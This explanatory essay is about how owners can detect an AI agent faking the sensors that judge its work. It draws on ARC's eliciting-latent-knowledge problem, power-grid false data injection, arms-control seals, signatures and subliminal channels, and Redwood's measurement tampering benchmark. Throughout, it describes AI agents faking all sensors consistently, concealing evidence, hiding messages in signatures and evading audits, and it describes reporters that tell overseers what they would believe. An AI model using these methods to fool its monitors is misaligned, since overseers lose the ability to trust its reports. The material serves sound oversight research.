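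They also acknowledge that completely successful tampering leaves no trace, and that some kinds may leave none even when they fail. People may tamper too, such as a burglar who tries to fake the sensors. Evidence of that attempt could plausibly appear whether or not the AI system stopped the burglar, so a method that looks for such attempts may fail to distinguish a well-defended vault from a robbed one.

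An agent could also arrange for its failures to look innocent. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, which discusses ways of getting models to reveal what they know, gives an extreme example in which an agent installs a device that cuts power to the agent's motors if the agent departs from an exact plan. A small mistake then prevents the tampering altogether instead of leaving it half finished.

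### False readings that fit a possible state

Operators of power grids have a similar problem. They can't measure everything directly, so a control centre works out the state of the grid from many meters. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, analyse the usual linear model:

z = Hx + e.

Here x contains the unknown state quantities, z the meter readings, and e the random errors. The matrix H describes how each reading depends on the state. The control centre finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, then calculates the *residual* z − Hx̂, the part of the readings that the estimate does not explain, and raises an alarm if the residual is large.

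Suppose somebody adds false signals equal to Hc, where c is some change in the state. The best estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the residual becomes

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

It hasn't changed, so the false readings set off an alarm only if the true ones would have. The false readings fit a possible state of the grid that differs from its actual state.

Three scales in the vault show the same effect. One weighs a 200-gram diamond, another weighs its 800-gram case, and a third weighs both together.

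| Situation | Diamond scale | Case scale | Combined scale | Readings consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond present | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Stolen, no tampering | 0 | 800 | 800 | Yes |
| Stolen, diamond scale faked | 200 | 800 | 800 | No |
| Stolen, diamond and combined scales faked | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Stolen, diamond and case scales faked | 200 | 600 | 800 | Yes |

Protecting the right subset of sensors closes this gap. In *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks*, Bi and Zhang (2013) prove that protecting a set of meters prevents undetectable false values for a quantity if and only if those meters alone determine it. In the vault, protecting the diamond scale is enough. Protecting both the case and combined scales also works, because subtracting the case's weight from the combined weight gives the diamond's weight. Protecting only the combined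 scale fails, as the last row shows.

Operators can also check some of the quantities independently, as *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* proposes. An owner who already knows the case weighs 800 grams will notice the false reading of 600.

Protection can be expensive because covering every unknown quantity takes at least as many protected meters as there are quantities, and a large grid may have several hundred. Bi and Zhang therefore look for the smallest set of meters that protects the most important quantities.

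Liu and colleagues stress that an outsider would find such an attack difficult. The attacker would have to know the grid's current layout, which changes often because of maintenance and breakdowns, and alter readings from meters that are often in guarded places. Experienced operators might also notice something odd. But an AI system that ran the vault might already have the knowledge and the access.

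### How many corrupted sensors are too many?

If one of three sensors is false and the other two are perfectly accurate, the owner can trust the two that agree. *Secure State Estimation* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) extends this to noisy sensors, where even readings from working sensors differ slightly. The method searches for a group of sensors whose readings stay consistent with a single estimate over a long period. The group may still include a false sensor, but only if that sensor barely reduces the estimate's accuracy.

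In a linear system without noise, the owner can recover the true state despite q corrupted sensors if and only if any two different states would produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi prove this in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (2012).

Suppose an empty vault and a full one differ on only 2q sensors. Someone who fakes q of them leaves half indicating a diamond and half indicating none, and the owner can't tell which half is false. So the owner can never correct for corruption in half or more of the sensors. With the vault's four sensors, the owner can correct for one fake, but two fakes produce a tie. Everitt and colleagues' 2q condition for corrupt rewards rests on the same majority argument.

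An attacker needs to corrupt fewer sensors to confuse a system's owner than to deceive the owner undetected. In an example from *Linear system security* (2017), an attacker must corrupt at least five of a system's seven sensors to escape detection. Corrupting three can be enough to stop the owner from working out the truth, although the owner will still know that something is wrong.

The owner may not need to know the whole state. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) studies a monitor that takes control of a mobile network away from an AI system when the network nears an unsafe state. The monitor only has to determine which side of the safety boundary the network is on. In the paper's example, determining this instead of the whole state raised the number of corrupted channels the monitor could tolerate from one to two or three, depending on how the boundary was defined.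 Trusted channels helped more. When the attacker could not influence three of the channels, the number it could tolerate rose from two to six, so all six remaining channels could be false at once.

When there are too few untampered sensors to determine the true state, several states may fit the readings. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) calls these *plausible* states. A cautious owner could send guards whenever the diamond is missing in any of them. This would prevent faked readings from hiding a theft, but it would let the faker cause false alarms.

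These guarantees assume that the owner has an accurate model and knows the maximum number of sensors an attacker could corrupt. Al-Eryani found that a model error of a fraction of a per cent could change the calculated number by a factor of three. The theorems also don't cover accurate readings of a misleading situation. For example, a phone can deliberately create poor reception and then report it correctly, and a camera can film a replica.

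### Training against every sensor

An optimizer that learns from all the sensors may get better at fooling them together. Suppose half of an agent's tampering attempts target the four sensors separately, which works 24% of the time, and the other half target only the shared computer, which works 50% of the time. If each round of training multiplies a method's frequency by its success rate, 97% of the agent's tampering will go through the computer after five rounds. The agent doesn't have to plan this shift, because only fakes that leave no contradiction earn reward.

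Roger and colleagues expect the same pressure on AI systems in training. A system may produce many real successes and many complete fakes but few partial fakes, which would leave developers without examples of what tampering looks like. The researchers suggest that people could create examples of partial tampering themselves.

The same process can also favour honest work. If guarding the diamond succeeds 60% of the time, honest work will become more common relative to both kinds of tampering. Training against every sensor makes the remaining fakes more consistent, but it makes fakes more common than honest successes only if faking works more often.

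This is why ARC considers hardening the sensors until tampering is harder than doing the task. AI systems could help design the sensors and look for their weaknesses. People would only have to decide whether a particular record could be the result of tampering, rather than recognize every fake, and they could reject anything suspicious.

But ARC warns that repeated hardening could produce systems that work well for a long time and then fail abruptly and catastrophically. Each repair removes a known way to cheat, so the agent may behave well until it can defeat all the sensors at once. ARC considers it unstable to rely on a balance of physical power to restrain systems that would tamper if they could.

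### Sensors kept out of training

Designers can leave some sensors out of the reward and look at them only afterwards. An agent gains nothing by faking these *hold-out* sensors, so it has no reason to try. It may still fool them by accident, since a replica that fools three cameras will probably fool a fourth. A hold-out scale is more useful than another camera because it measures weight rather than appearance.

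The agent may also discover the extra sensors. ARC suggests it could notice them directly or infer their probable locations from people's past behaviour. This matters if the agent expects people to act on what those sensors show.

A related proposal is to train a model to predict any sensor's reading from a description of the sensor, then use it to predict the readings of sensors nobody has built. ARC objects that the model learns only from real sensors, so it might treat the description of an unbuilt one as a sign that something strange has happened to the data. And if the agent would have found and faked the sensor had it existed, the faked reading may be the correct prediction.

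Hold-out sensors become less reliable when developers use them to choose between models. Suppose the sensors catch 90% of tampering agents and never flag an honest one. The developers think their training method is equally likely to produce 10% tampering agents or 90%. If the first agent passes, the chance that it tampers is 9%. If two agents fail and the next one passes, the chance is 45%, because the failures make the 90% rate more likely.

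Testing more agents also makes it more likely that some tampering goes undetected. If 20 agents all tamper, there is still an 88% chance that at least one passes. If developers then keep adjusting the training until agents pass, they select for whatever the hold-out misses, and the hold-out in effect becomes another training sensor. It is most useful as a warning to reconsider the method, after which developers need a new hold-out.

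### Inspections at unpredictable times

An owner can make it hard to predict which sensors will be used, rather than hiding one permanently. In *Sensor Scheduling-Based Detection of False Data Injection Attacks*, Obata, Kobayashi and Yamashita (2022) propose randomly choosing which sensors to use to estimate a power grid's state. This can expose a fake that fits only some combinations of sensors, but not one whose readings on every sensor fit a single possible state, because the residual would be unchanged for any combination.

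A surprise visit can include checks beyond the installed sensors, such as an examination by a jeweller. Suppose an inspector visits on a random 5% of days and recognizes a fake 80% of the time. A fake then has a 4% chance of being discovered each day, and a 98% chance over 100 days. Such visits are a strong check on tampering that has to last, such as a replica, but a weak one on an agent that needs to deceive people only once or whose reward is already final when the inspector arrives.

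ARC points out that if an AI system designs the inspection, an experiment meant to reveal tampering could itself tamper, producing alarming evidence in a normal vault. Measuring how quickly an experiment produces such evidence may not solve this. Heavy tampering may take longer to undo than false evidence takes to create, so the most thoroughly faked vault could look the safest.

### The cost of physical detail

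A real diamond already has the right weight, hardness and sparkle. A faker has to reproduce every property that someone might test and keep them consistent when an inspector moves or scratches the stone. Each new kind of test makes faking the diamond harder but makes guarding it only slightly harder. Seals and signatures can make faking harder still.

This is a good reason to expect that faking will often be harder than doing the task, but it doesn't make faking impossible. ARC imagines an army of tiny machines that replace the objects in a room and imitate the result of almost any experiment. If someone broke an egg, the machines would simulate the crack and quickly make the yolk. ARC offers this only as a possibility.

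A more ordinary agent could save effort by changing the stored readings, since it would then have to imitate only the data, not the physical object. Detailed physical evidence therefore helps most when people can examine the object directly or keep separate records.

### When would faking pay?

Suppose the agent gains 1 point if every sensor shows a diamond, loses 1 point if the sensor readings conflict or an inspection exposes a fake, and gets nothing if every sensor shows that the diamond is gone. Honest work succeeds 30% of the time, so it averages 0.30 points.

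| Conditions | Average points from tampering |
|---|---|
| Four independent sensors | −0.51 |
| Four sensors with a shared computer | 0.24 |
| Shared computer, and inspections expose a quarter of complete fakes | −0.07 |
| Shared computer, and the agent tampers only when it knows it will succeed | 0.73 |

In the last row, the agent does honest work whenever a fake would fail. In the other rows it always tampers, and does worse than it would by working honestly. But if the task were so hard that honest work succeeded only 10% of the time, tampering through the shared computer would do better than honest work, even if the agent didn't know when a fake would fail.

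Whether a capable optimizer would fake every sensor depends on how hard faking is compared with the task, how independent the sensors are, and how much the agent knows about them. Knowledge has the largest effect in this example because the penalty for disagreement deters only an agent whose fakes might fail, and an agent that can tell in advance which fakes will work never leaves contradictory readings. An owner can reduce that knowledge by moving sensors and adding new kinds without warning, much as changes in a power grid's layout make it harder for outsiders to falsify its readings.

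## How do engineers and treaty inspectors trust a sensor in someone else's hands?

A government can monitor another country for secret nuclear tests by measuring ground tremors, but it may have to put its seismic station on that country's territory. The watched country can then reach the sensor, just as the vault's AI system can reach the camera. Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* reports that engineers at an American weapons laboratory built such a station, designed to run unattended, in less than 18 months in the late 1970s, while negotiators were trying to restrict underground tests further.

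Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia, worked on the problem such a station creates. The *monitor*, which receives the data, fears that the *host*, on whose territory the station stands, will forge or alter them. The host fears that the monitor's equipment will send more than seismic readings. Encrypting everything would reassure the monitor but alarm the host, which could no longer tell what was being sent. The solution was *authentication without secrecy*, in which the host can read every message but can't produce a false one that the monitor would accept.

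### Readable data that the host cannot forge

Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, gives an example in which each message is a 48-bit number. The station adds 16 zeros to the end and encrypts all 64 bits together, so that changing any part of the encrypted message scrambles the whole. The monitor decrypts the message and accepts it only if it ends in 16 zeros. Of the 2⁶⁴ possible encrypted messages, 2⁴⁸ pass this test, so a forger who doesn't know the key and picks one at random succeeds with probability

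2⁴⁸ / 2⁶⁴ = 1/65,536.

The host needs a key to read the messages. If the same key encrypts and decrypts, a host that had it could also encrypt false readings. So the monitor can hand over a key only after receiving the message, and the next message needs a new key. Until it gets the key, the host has to trust that the message contains nothing but the readings. Simmons notes that this risk may be unacceptable for a long message.

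A system with two keys avoids the delay. The encryption key stays secret inside the station, and the host has the decryption key from the beginning. The host decrypts each message, checks that it contains only the expected data, and forwards it. The host can't work out the encryption key from the decryption key, so it can read messages but can't forge them.

Digital signatures use the same idea but can leave the message itself unencrypted. A toy version of RSA, a widely used method, shows the steps:

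1. The station keeps the number 7 secret. Everyone knows the numbers 3 and 33.
2. To sign the reading 4, the station computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. It sends the reading 4 with the signature 16.
3. Anyone can check the signature by computing 16³ = 4,096 and dividing by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the reading.
4. If the host changes the reading to 5, the check still gives 4, so the monitor rejects the message. The correct signature for 5 is 14, but computing it takes the secret number.

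With numbers this small, the host could find 14 by trying every possibility. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and sign a short digest of the message, called a hash.

A valid signature doesn't show that a reading is new. The host could save the station's signed messages from a quiet day and send them again on the day of a test. Simmons's *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* includes repeated and delayed messages among the things authentication has to detect. As a precaution, the station usually includes the time or a serial number in each message it signs.

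Signatures are especially useful when many states monitor one another. If they all shared one secret key, every state that could check the data could also forge it. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommends public-key methods for this situation.

### Messages hidden in valid signatures

Simmons found that a two-key system may still not protect the host. Suppose the cryptographic method secretly allows two encrypted versions of every reading, both of which decrypt to the same reading. The host sees nothing wrong with either, but the station can send one version to mean 0 and the other to mean 1. Simmons called this a *subliminal channel*. Some signature methods can carry much more than one hidden bit. In Taher ElGamal's method, the signer picks a random number for each signature. A signer who replaces that number with a hidden message can send as much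 hidden information as open information to anyone who knows the signer's secret signing key.

*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts that in 1978 the United States was considering a way for the Soviet Union to count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The scheme's messages needed signatures that the Soviet Union could check and the United States could not forge. Even a small leak could matter, because ten hidden bits are enough to identify one silo among 1,000.

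Sandia's eventual solution was to chain two or more authentication systems, each from a different party. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* explains that each party has to trust only the system it contributed, and that all of them would have to collude to forge data undetectably. Everyone can read all the data at any time. The paper calls this a complete technical solution, but it assumes that the only way to cheat is to manipulate the data.

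### Seals and enclosures

The station's secret key is inside a box on the host's territory. A host that opened the box and copied the key could sign any reading it liked. It could also leave the key alone and connect the signing device to a false source of readings.

A *tamper-proof* device is supposed to be impossible to open, which is very difficult to achieve if an intruder has months alone with it. A *tamper-evident* device only has to show that someone has interfered with it. This is easier, but it protects nothing unless somebody inspects the device and acts on what they find.

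*Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) distinguishes a seal, which covers an opening, from an enclosure, which also reveals whether someone has drilled through the side. Some enclosures are made of anodized aluminium, and a cut shows because the surface layer looks different from the metal underneath. Others are ceramic or glass and break into pieces that are hard to reassemble. Optical fibres can run through the walls, so that a cut stops the light. If the host owns the container and won't let inspectors modify it, the inspectors can measure its response to electric currents, which drilling and re-welding would change.

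These methods have practical drawbacks. Ordinary work in a nuclear plant can scratch a surface that is meant to reveal tampering by showing scratches. A light sensor inside a dark box detects when the box is opened, but the box is dark again once it closes, so the sensor needs a record that the intruder can't erase or falsify.

A host might also swap the whole sensor. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* proposes a detector with an irregular internal structure. Before handing it over, the inspector shines a laser into it from randomly chosen positions and angles and privately records the response to each. A substitute would have to reproduce responses that the host has never seen.

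The largest user of such equipment is probably the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In June 2025 it had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states (IAEA, 2025). An undated IAEA account mentions more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals. The newest camera system uses tamper-indicating containers. The traditional metal seal has unique markings inside its cap, and inspectors cut the seal off and take it to headquarters for comparison. They can check a newer design on the spot. In 2021 the IAEA verified 27,900 seals.

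Seals may deserve less trust than these numbers indicate. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory examined 198 seals it had not studied before and defeated each one at least once. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reports that every seal failed quickly against simple methods available to almost anyone. Expensive seals were not reliably better than cheap ones, and high-tech seals were no harder to defeat than many low-tech ones. Simple changes to a seal or its use often helped a great deal, but users almost never made them. The study is too old to show how well current seals work, but it does show that seals at any price need testing by people who are trying to defeat them.

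### A signed photograph of a screen

Suppose the vault's camera has a perfect seal, its key has never leaked, and it signs every picture together with the time. The agent puts a screen in front of the lens and plays a film of the diamond. The camera photographs the screen, adds the correct time and signs the picture. The owner's check correctly confirms that the picture came from that camera at that time and hasn't been changed since, but the diamond may be gone.

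The channel from the diamond to the owner is

diamond → light at the lens → sensor → signed record → owner.

The seal protects the sensor and the signature protects everything after it, but neither protects the causal link between the diamond and the light that reaches the sensor. The tamper-proof date stamps in Rajasthan's schools had the same limit.

Signatures can still remove the easiest way to cheat. Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of altering the stored record and, if that fails, a 20% chance of staging a convincing scene. It succeeds 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 68% of the time. Perfect seals and signatures would reduce this to 20%, but better cryptography could not reduce it further.

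The owner could make staging harder by switching on a lamp at a random moment and looking for its reflection in the stone. An old film would fail this test, but a screen showing a good enough simulation of the room could pass.

Seismic monitors have an advantage here, because an explosion also shakes the ground under stations that the host does not control. Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes how the network that monitors for nuclear tests protects its stations with locked vaults and intrusion switches and validates their signed data. Analysts also look for sudden changes in a station's background noise and compare its signals with those from the rest of the network, which can reveal a false signal even if its signature is valid.

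### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

Staged scenes are a central problem in verifying the dismantling of nuclear warheads. The host presents a closed container and declares that it holds a warhead, but inspectors can't look inside because the warhead's design is secret. Agreements between the United States and Russia have avoided this problem by counting missiles, submarines and bombers instead.

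Yan and Glaser's *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* reviews two ways to check an item's contents. The *attribute* approach checks for agreed properties. For example, a system that Russian scientists demonstrated in 2009 tested whether an item contained plutonium, whether it contained more than 2 kilograms, and whether the plutonium's isotope ratio was below a set limit. The *template* approach compares the item's radiation with a record from a reference warhead. Templates are generally harder to cheat, because a host that knows the attribute thresholds also knows how much material it can remove without failing.

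Both approaches produce secret data, so designers put the measurements behind an *information barrier*, a system that analyses them automatically and shows only a yes or a no. Both sides must then trust the barrier. The inspector fears a hidden function that approves fakes, and the host fears a hidden channel that leaks the design. Yan and Glaser call these fears serious obstacles to adopting such systems.

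Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way around the barrier in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). A zero-knowledge protocol convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and this one does so by never recording the secret data. Their earlier paper, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, explains the idea with marbles.

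Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold equal numbers of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets, and Bob counts the marbles in each. If he finds 1,037 in both, he knows that the bags matched, but not whether each held 37 marbles or 52. If Alice had prepared one unequal pair, he would have had a 90% chance of finding it.

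Warhead inspections use neutrons instead of marbles. Suppose a detector would register 1,200 neutrons with nothing in the way and 700 behind a genuine warhead. The host secretly preloads the detector with 500 counts. A genuine warhead then brings the total to about 1,200 at every position, which the inspector could have predicted without measuring anything. A fake that lets different numbers of neutrons through produces different totals.

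The host could try to prepare preloads that match its fakes. To prevent this, the inspector decides at random which preloaded detectors to use with the reference warhead and which with the other items. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, calculate how well this works. Let n be the number of items including the reference, and β the highest chance that a mismatched item passes. The host's best strategy is to present n − 1 fakes with matching preloads. It then escapes with a probability of at most

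1/n + (1 − 1/n)β.

With ten items and β at 0.1, this is 0.19, and repeating the test lowers it.

Philippe and colleagues tried the method on steel and aluminium cubes under a hood. The correct arrangement gave counts that varied randomly around the expected total of 1,191. Of the four altered arrangements, three stood out clearly. The fourth, with an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, was harder to detect because chance alone would produce a deviation that large about 1.3% of the time.

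In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia reviewed the proposal and considered the inspector's last-minute choice valuable whatever detector is used. But a match only shows that the items are alike, and they might all be identical empty containers, so at least one reference item has to be genuine. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* suggests taking a randomly chosen weapon from a missile base during an unannounced visit and keeping it under joint custody from then on.

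The Sandia group also warned that a failed match can reveal secrets. If the neutron source didn't run, for example, the detectors would show the entire preload. Small alignment errors could leak the design gradually over many inspections.

In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (2026), Kowitt, Moore and colleagues built an information barrier without any digital electronics. Its circuit has about 500 components, large enough to X-ray or take apart. It shows only how many neutrons arrive within agreed time windows, and a foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam helps to hide the item's composition. The test compared the count in a window where uranium-235 absorbs neutrons strongly with the count in a window where it does not. The ratio was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of about six standard errors.

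These were simple plates, and the researchers have not yet tested plutonium or a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. Somebody could also substitute a component before delivery, and the detector, cables and neutron source need their own authentication. One suggested safeguard is for the inspectors to supply n copies of the instrument and for the host to take apart all but two. If two copies have hidden functions, the chance that exactly those two remain is 2/[n(n − 1)], or about 0.5% for 20 copies. If only one of the 20 has been altered, the chance that it remains is 10%.

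No state has yet tried to verify the dismantling of warheads under an agreement with another party, according to Kowitt and colleagues. The New START treaty, which limited deployed strategic weapons, expired in February 2026.

### Monitoring chips and data centres

Proposals for international limits on AI development borrow many of these methods. Here the host is the owner of a data centre, and the inspectors want to know whether its chips are being used to train a prohibited model.

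*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that provides for tamper-proof cameras, monitoring mechanisms built into chips, and on-site inspectors. According to the draft, reasonable assurance would probably take some combination of these, because power use, heat and network traffic measured from outside give only clues. The draft does not depend on every monitoring technology being ready. If the treaty's technical body decides the available methods are not good enough, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors or other approved means must confirm that they stay off.

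*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that a few standard electricity meters might measure a whole data centre's power use, but precise readings for individual chips could require a device between each chip and its power supply, in thousands of places. The devices could be tamper-evident and regularly inspected, or tamper-proof, which the paper describes as much harder technically. To reassure the data centre's owner, the paper suggests letting the owner check a random sample of the devices for unauthorized functions, an idea borrowed from the IAEA.

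*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assesses how feasible various checks are. Inspectors could detect undeclared chips by comparing a data centre's actual power use with what its declared chips should need. Checking that nobody has modified the chips would be easy "if we have good tamper-evident chips to begin with". According to the survey, confirming that a building is secure against chip theft would probably be easier than confirming that it is secure enough to protect a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training.

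A signed power reading has the same limit as a signed photograph. It can show that a chip was busy, but not whether the chip was training a prohibited model or answering users' questions. The draft treaty would therefore allow limits on communication between chips to help inspectors tell permitted use from prohibited training.

Owners of AI agents face a related problem when the agents can edit the records of their own conduct. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) show that rare random audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives concealment, the agent can't learn in advance what an audit will check, and penalties can exceed the loss of the task's reward. They also show that no audit rate or penalty is enough if agents can gain more from misconduct than they lose by erasing the evidence. An agent's command history is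 more likely to survive if a separate machine signs and stores each entry before the agent can edit it.

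## Can tampering be detected from what a model knows?

An owner who can't trust the vault's records may still learn something from the model that predicts them. Suppose one plan involves hanging a photograph over the camera lens. An accurate predictor must account for the photograph, or it would predict footage of an empty pedestal after a burglary. In this sense the predictor "knows" about the photograph, although the footage doesn't reveal it. Christiano and colleagues asked how to train a model to report such facts, a problem they named *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK.

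### Two reporters with the same answers

The obvious method is to train a second network, the *reporter*. It reads the predictor's *activations*, the numbers its artificial neurons produce, and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" During training, people supply the correct answers for situations they understand.

The reporter could learn either of two rules from this. A *direct translator* finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into words. *Prizes for ELK proposals* explains that a *human simulator* takes only the observations from the predictor and fills in the rest by reasoning as a person would. Both give the same answers wherever people are right. If somebody has hacked the camera to hide a theft, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is there. People can't correct the simulator by labelling more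 of these cases, because they would be fooled and label them wrongly.

Friedl and colleagues use the same ambiguity to prove that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee honest reports. Many proposals therefore involve checking how the reporter works as well as what it answers. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for such proposals and received 197. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample to each main family of proposals.

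| Proposal | How a dishonest reporter could still win |
|---|---|
| Prefer reporters whose answers vary even when the footage is the same | It picks at random among the situations that fit the footage. |
| Reject reporters that would help someone predict people's beliefs | It scrambles its own computation so that nobody can reuse it. |
| Prefer reporters whose answers change little when the predictor's activations change little | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change. |
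| Prefer reporters that use few of the predictor's activations | Working out what a person will believe sometimes takes fewer than working out the truth. |
| Prefer reporters whose answers help another AI system with a task | It hides information in its answers to questions that people can't check. |

These are worst-case arguments about networks that might exist, not observations of trained networks. They mostly assume that simulating a person is simpler or faster than translating. ARC sees little reason to expect that in a small grid world with a diamond, two cameras and a pressure plate, and thinks ordinary training there should produce an honest reporter.

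### Redwood's benchmark

The experimental work began in 2023, when Roger and colleagues set out to tell whether a set of good measurements was genuine. This is a narrower problem than building a reporter that answers anything people ask.

Each example in their benchmark consists of a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true outcome. In the *trusted set* of easy cases, the measurements always match the outcome. In the *untrusted set* they may not, and the detector never sees the true outcome during training. A *real positive* is an example whose measurements are all positive because the outcome occurred, and a *fake positive* is one whose measurements are all positive even though it did not. Developers might get a trusted set from the period when an AI system only imitates people, before reinforcement learning makes its behaviour hard to follow.

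The score for a detector is

P(a random real positive ranks above a random fake positive),

which statisticians call the AUROC. Guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect detector earns 1. If two real positives get 0.9 and 0.6 and two fakes get 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the score is 0.75.

| Dataset | True outcome | Measurements | Training examples | Fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
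| Vault code | A Python list still contains a "Diamond" object | The list's greatest shine, its greatest hardness, and whether its printed form includes "Diamond" | 25,000 in each of 8 versions | 8% |
| Generated stories | An AI system in a story really makes its target profit | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phone and in the transaction records | 3,825 | 13% |
| Text properties | A text meets the last condition in a list | Whether an edited version contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | 5,313 | 2% |
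| Function correctness | A program is correct | The results of 5 to 10 tests | 113,560 | 4.5% |

In the vault code, a "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines that may change the list. In one fake positive, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the functions that report shine and print the list. The robber then removes the diamond, but all three measurements are still positive.

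The stories are closer to the problem of judging an AI system's plans, but GPT-4 wrote them and supplied both the auditor's findings and the "true" outcome. The text dataset is deliberately convoluted. Meeting the last condition triggers edits that produce all three measured features, but other conditions can trigger similar edits. In the last dataset, a fake positive is a wrong program that happens to pass its tests, so the measurement is weak, but nobody has tampered with it.

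### How the detectors work

Every technique uses a language model that already contains some knowledge of code or text. Most first fine-tune it to predict the measurements, including the false ones. Let h(x) be its activations on text x at the point where it predicts whether all the measurements will be good. A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads them:

p(x) = σ(w·h(x) + b).

Training sets w and b, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The probing techniques differ mainly in which examples the probe is trained to separate.

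| Technique | Method |
|---|---|
| Trusted fine-tuning (baseline) | Train the whole model to predict good measurements on the trusted set, and hope that this carries over. |
| Untrusted fine-tuning (baseline) | Train it to predict measurements on all the data, and treat less confident predictions as suspicious. |
| Trusted probe | Keep the measurement predictor and train only a new probe on the trusted set. |
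| Evidence-of-tampering probe | Separate trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree. |
| Dirtiness probe | Separate trusted positives from untrusted positives, and hope that the fakes look least like the trusted ones. |
| Probing after concept erasure | Delete the information about whether all measurements are good, then train a probe on the trusted set. |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | Train on every individual measurement, but leave untrusted positives out when training the prediction that all are good. |

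The evidence-of-tampering probe uses the traces that failed tampering leaves. Its training data contain no examples of complete tampering, so it works only if the model represents complete and partial tampering similarly.

Concept erasure removes a direction that can't help, since real and fake positives both have good measurements. Let d be the average of h over untrusted positives minus its average over the other untrusted examples. The technique replaces h with

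h − (h·d / d·d) d

and then trains the probe on what remains.

### Results on the four datasets

On the vault code, four techniques beat both baselines. The evidence-of-tampering probe scored 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. They did about as well on code that used only kinds of action that did not appear in training.

The benchmark paper states in its account of the results that no technique came close to a probe trained on the true outcomes, but its summary table lists four that did. The best technique scored 0.93 and no score can exceed 1, so it was at most 0.07 below the probe, which favours the table. At 0.93, however, a fake still outranks a real positive in 7% of pairs.

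A detector also needs a threshold before it can be used. Roger and colleagues chose one without using the true outcomes, by fitting two overlapping bell curves to the scores of all the positives. They aimed to let through 5% of fakes, and the evidence-of-tampering probe let through 3.8%. The same threshold would also reject about 38% of real positives if the scores of real and fake positives followed bell curves of equal width.

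On the generated stories, the evidence-of-tampering probe did best, followed by the dirtiness probe and concept erasure, but all scored far below the ceiling, which was nearly perfect. Probes trained on the trusted set scored below 0.5, so they tended to rank fakes above real successes.

The best technique, a probe on the measurement predictor, stopped working in one variation, where each text stated whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The probe had apparently learned to predict whether an overseer would notice something, rather than whether tampering took place. Training the whole model to predict evidence of tampering, instead of using a probe, raised the score to between 0.9 and 0.95 in some versions.

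**Text properties.** The evidence-of-tampering and dirtiness probes beat the baselines but did not approach the ceiling.

On function correctness, no method clearly beat the simple baselines. The model was also poor at predicting individual test results, with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with at least 0.92 on the vault code and stories. It could predict a test result by checking only the lines the test runs, so it may never have computed whether the program was correct. In that case, there would be no knowledge of correctness to read out.

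It is unclear whether these last two results reflect a fault in the techniques or in the data. In both datasets, measurements can disagree for reasons other than tampering, so neither contains the strong evidence that a failed attempt at tampering might leave.

Even when a technique works, its success does not show why. Exclusion fine-tuning is meant to break the link between signs of tampering and the prediction that all measurements are good. Roger and colleagues doubt that this explains its success, because a version without one of its two parts scored 0.90 on the vault code, slightly more than the full method.

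A developer could also ask a language model whether the measurements are genuine. GPT-4 can do this for some of the data, since its answers were used as the true outcomes there. Roger and colleagues expect this to fail when a model has information that people lack, because the model may act as a human simulator and answer with what people would think.

Later in 2023, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* connected the benchmark to work at OpenAI on training strong models with labels from weaker ones. Tampering detection adds structure to that problem because each example has several measurements, which are known to be right in some cases. A reader of *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* also published code for training a measurement predictor while trying to replicate the work.

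### Did the diamond appear for the usual reason?

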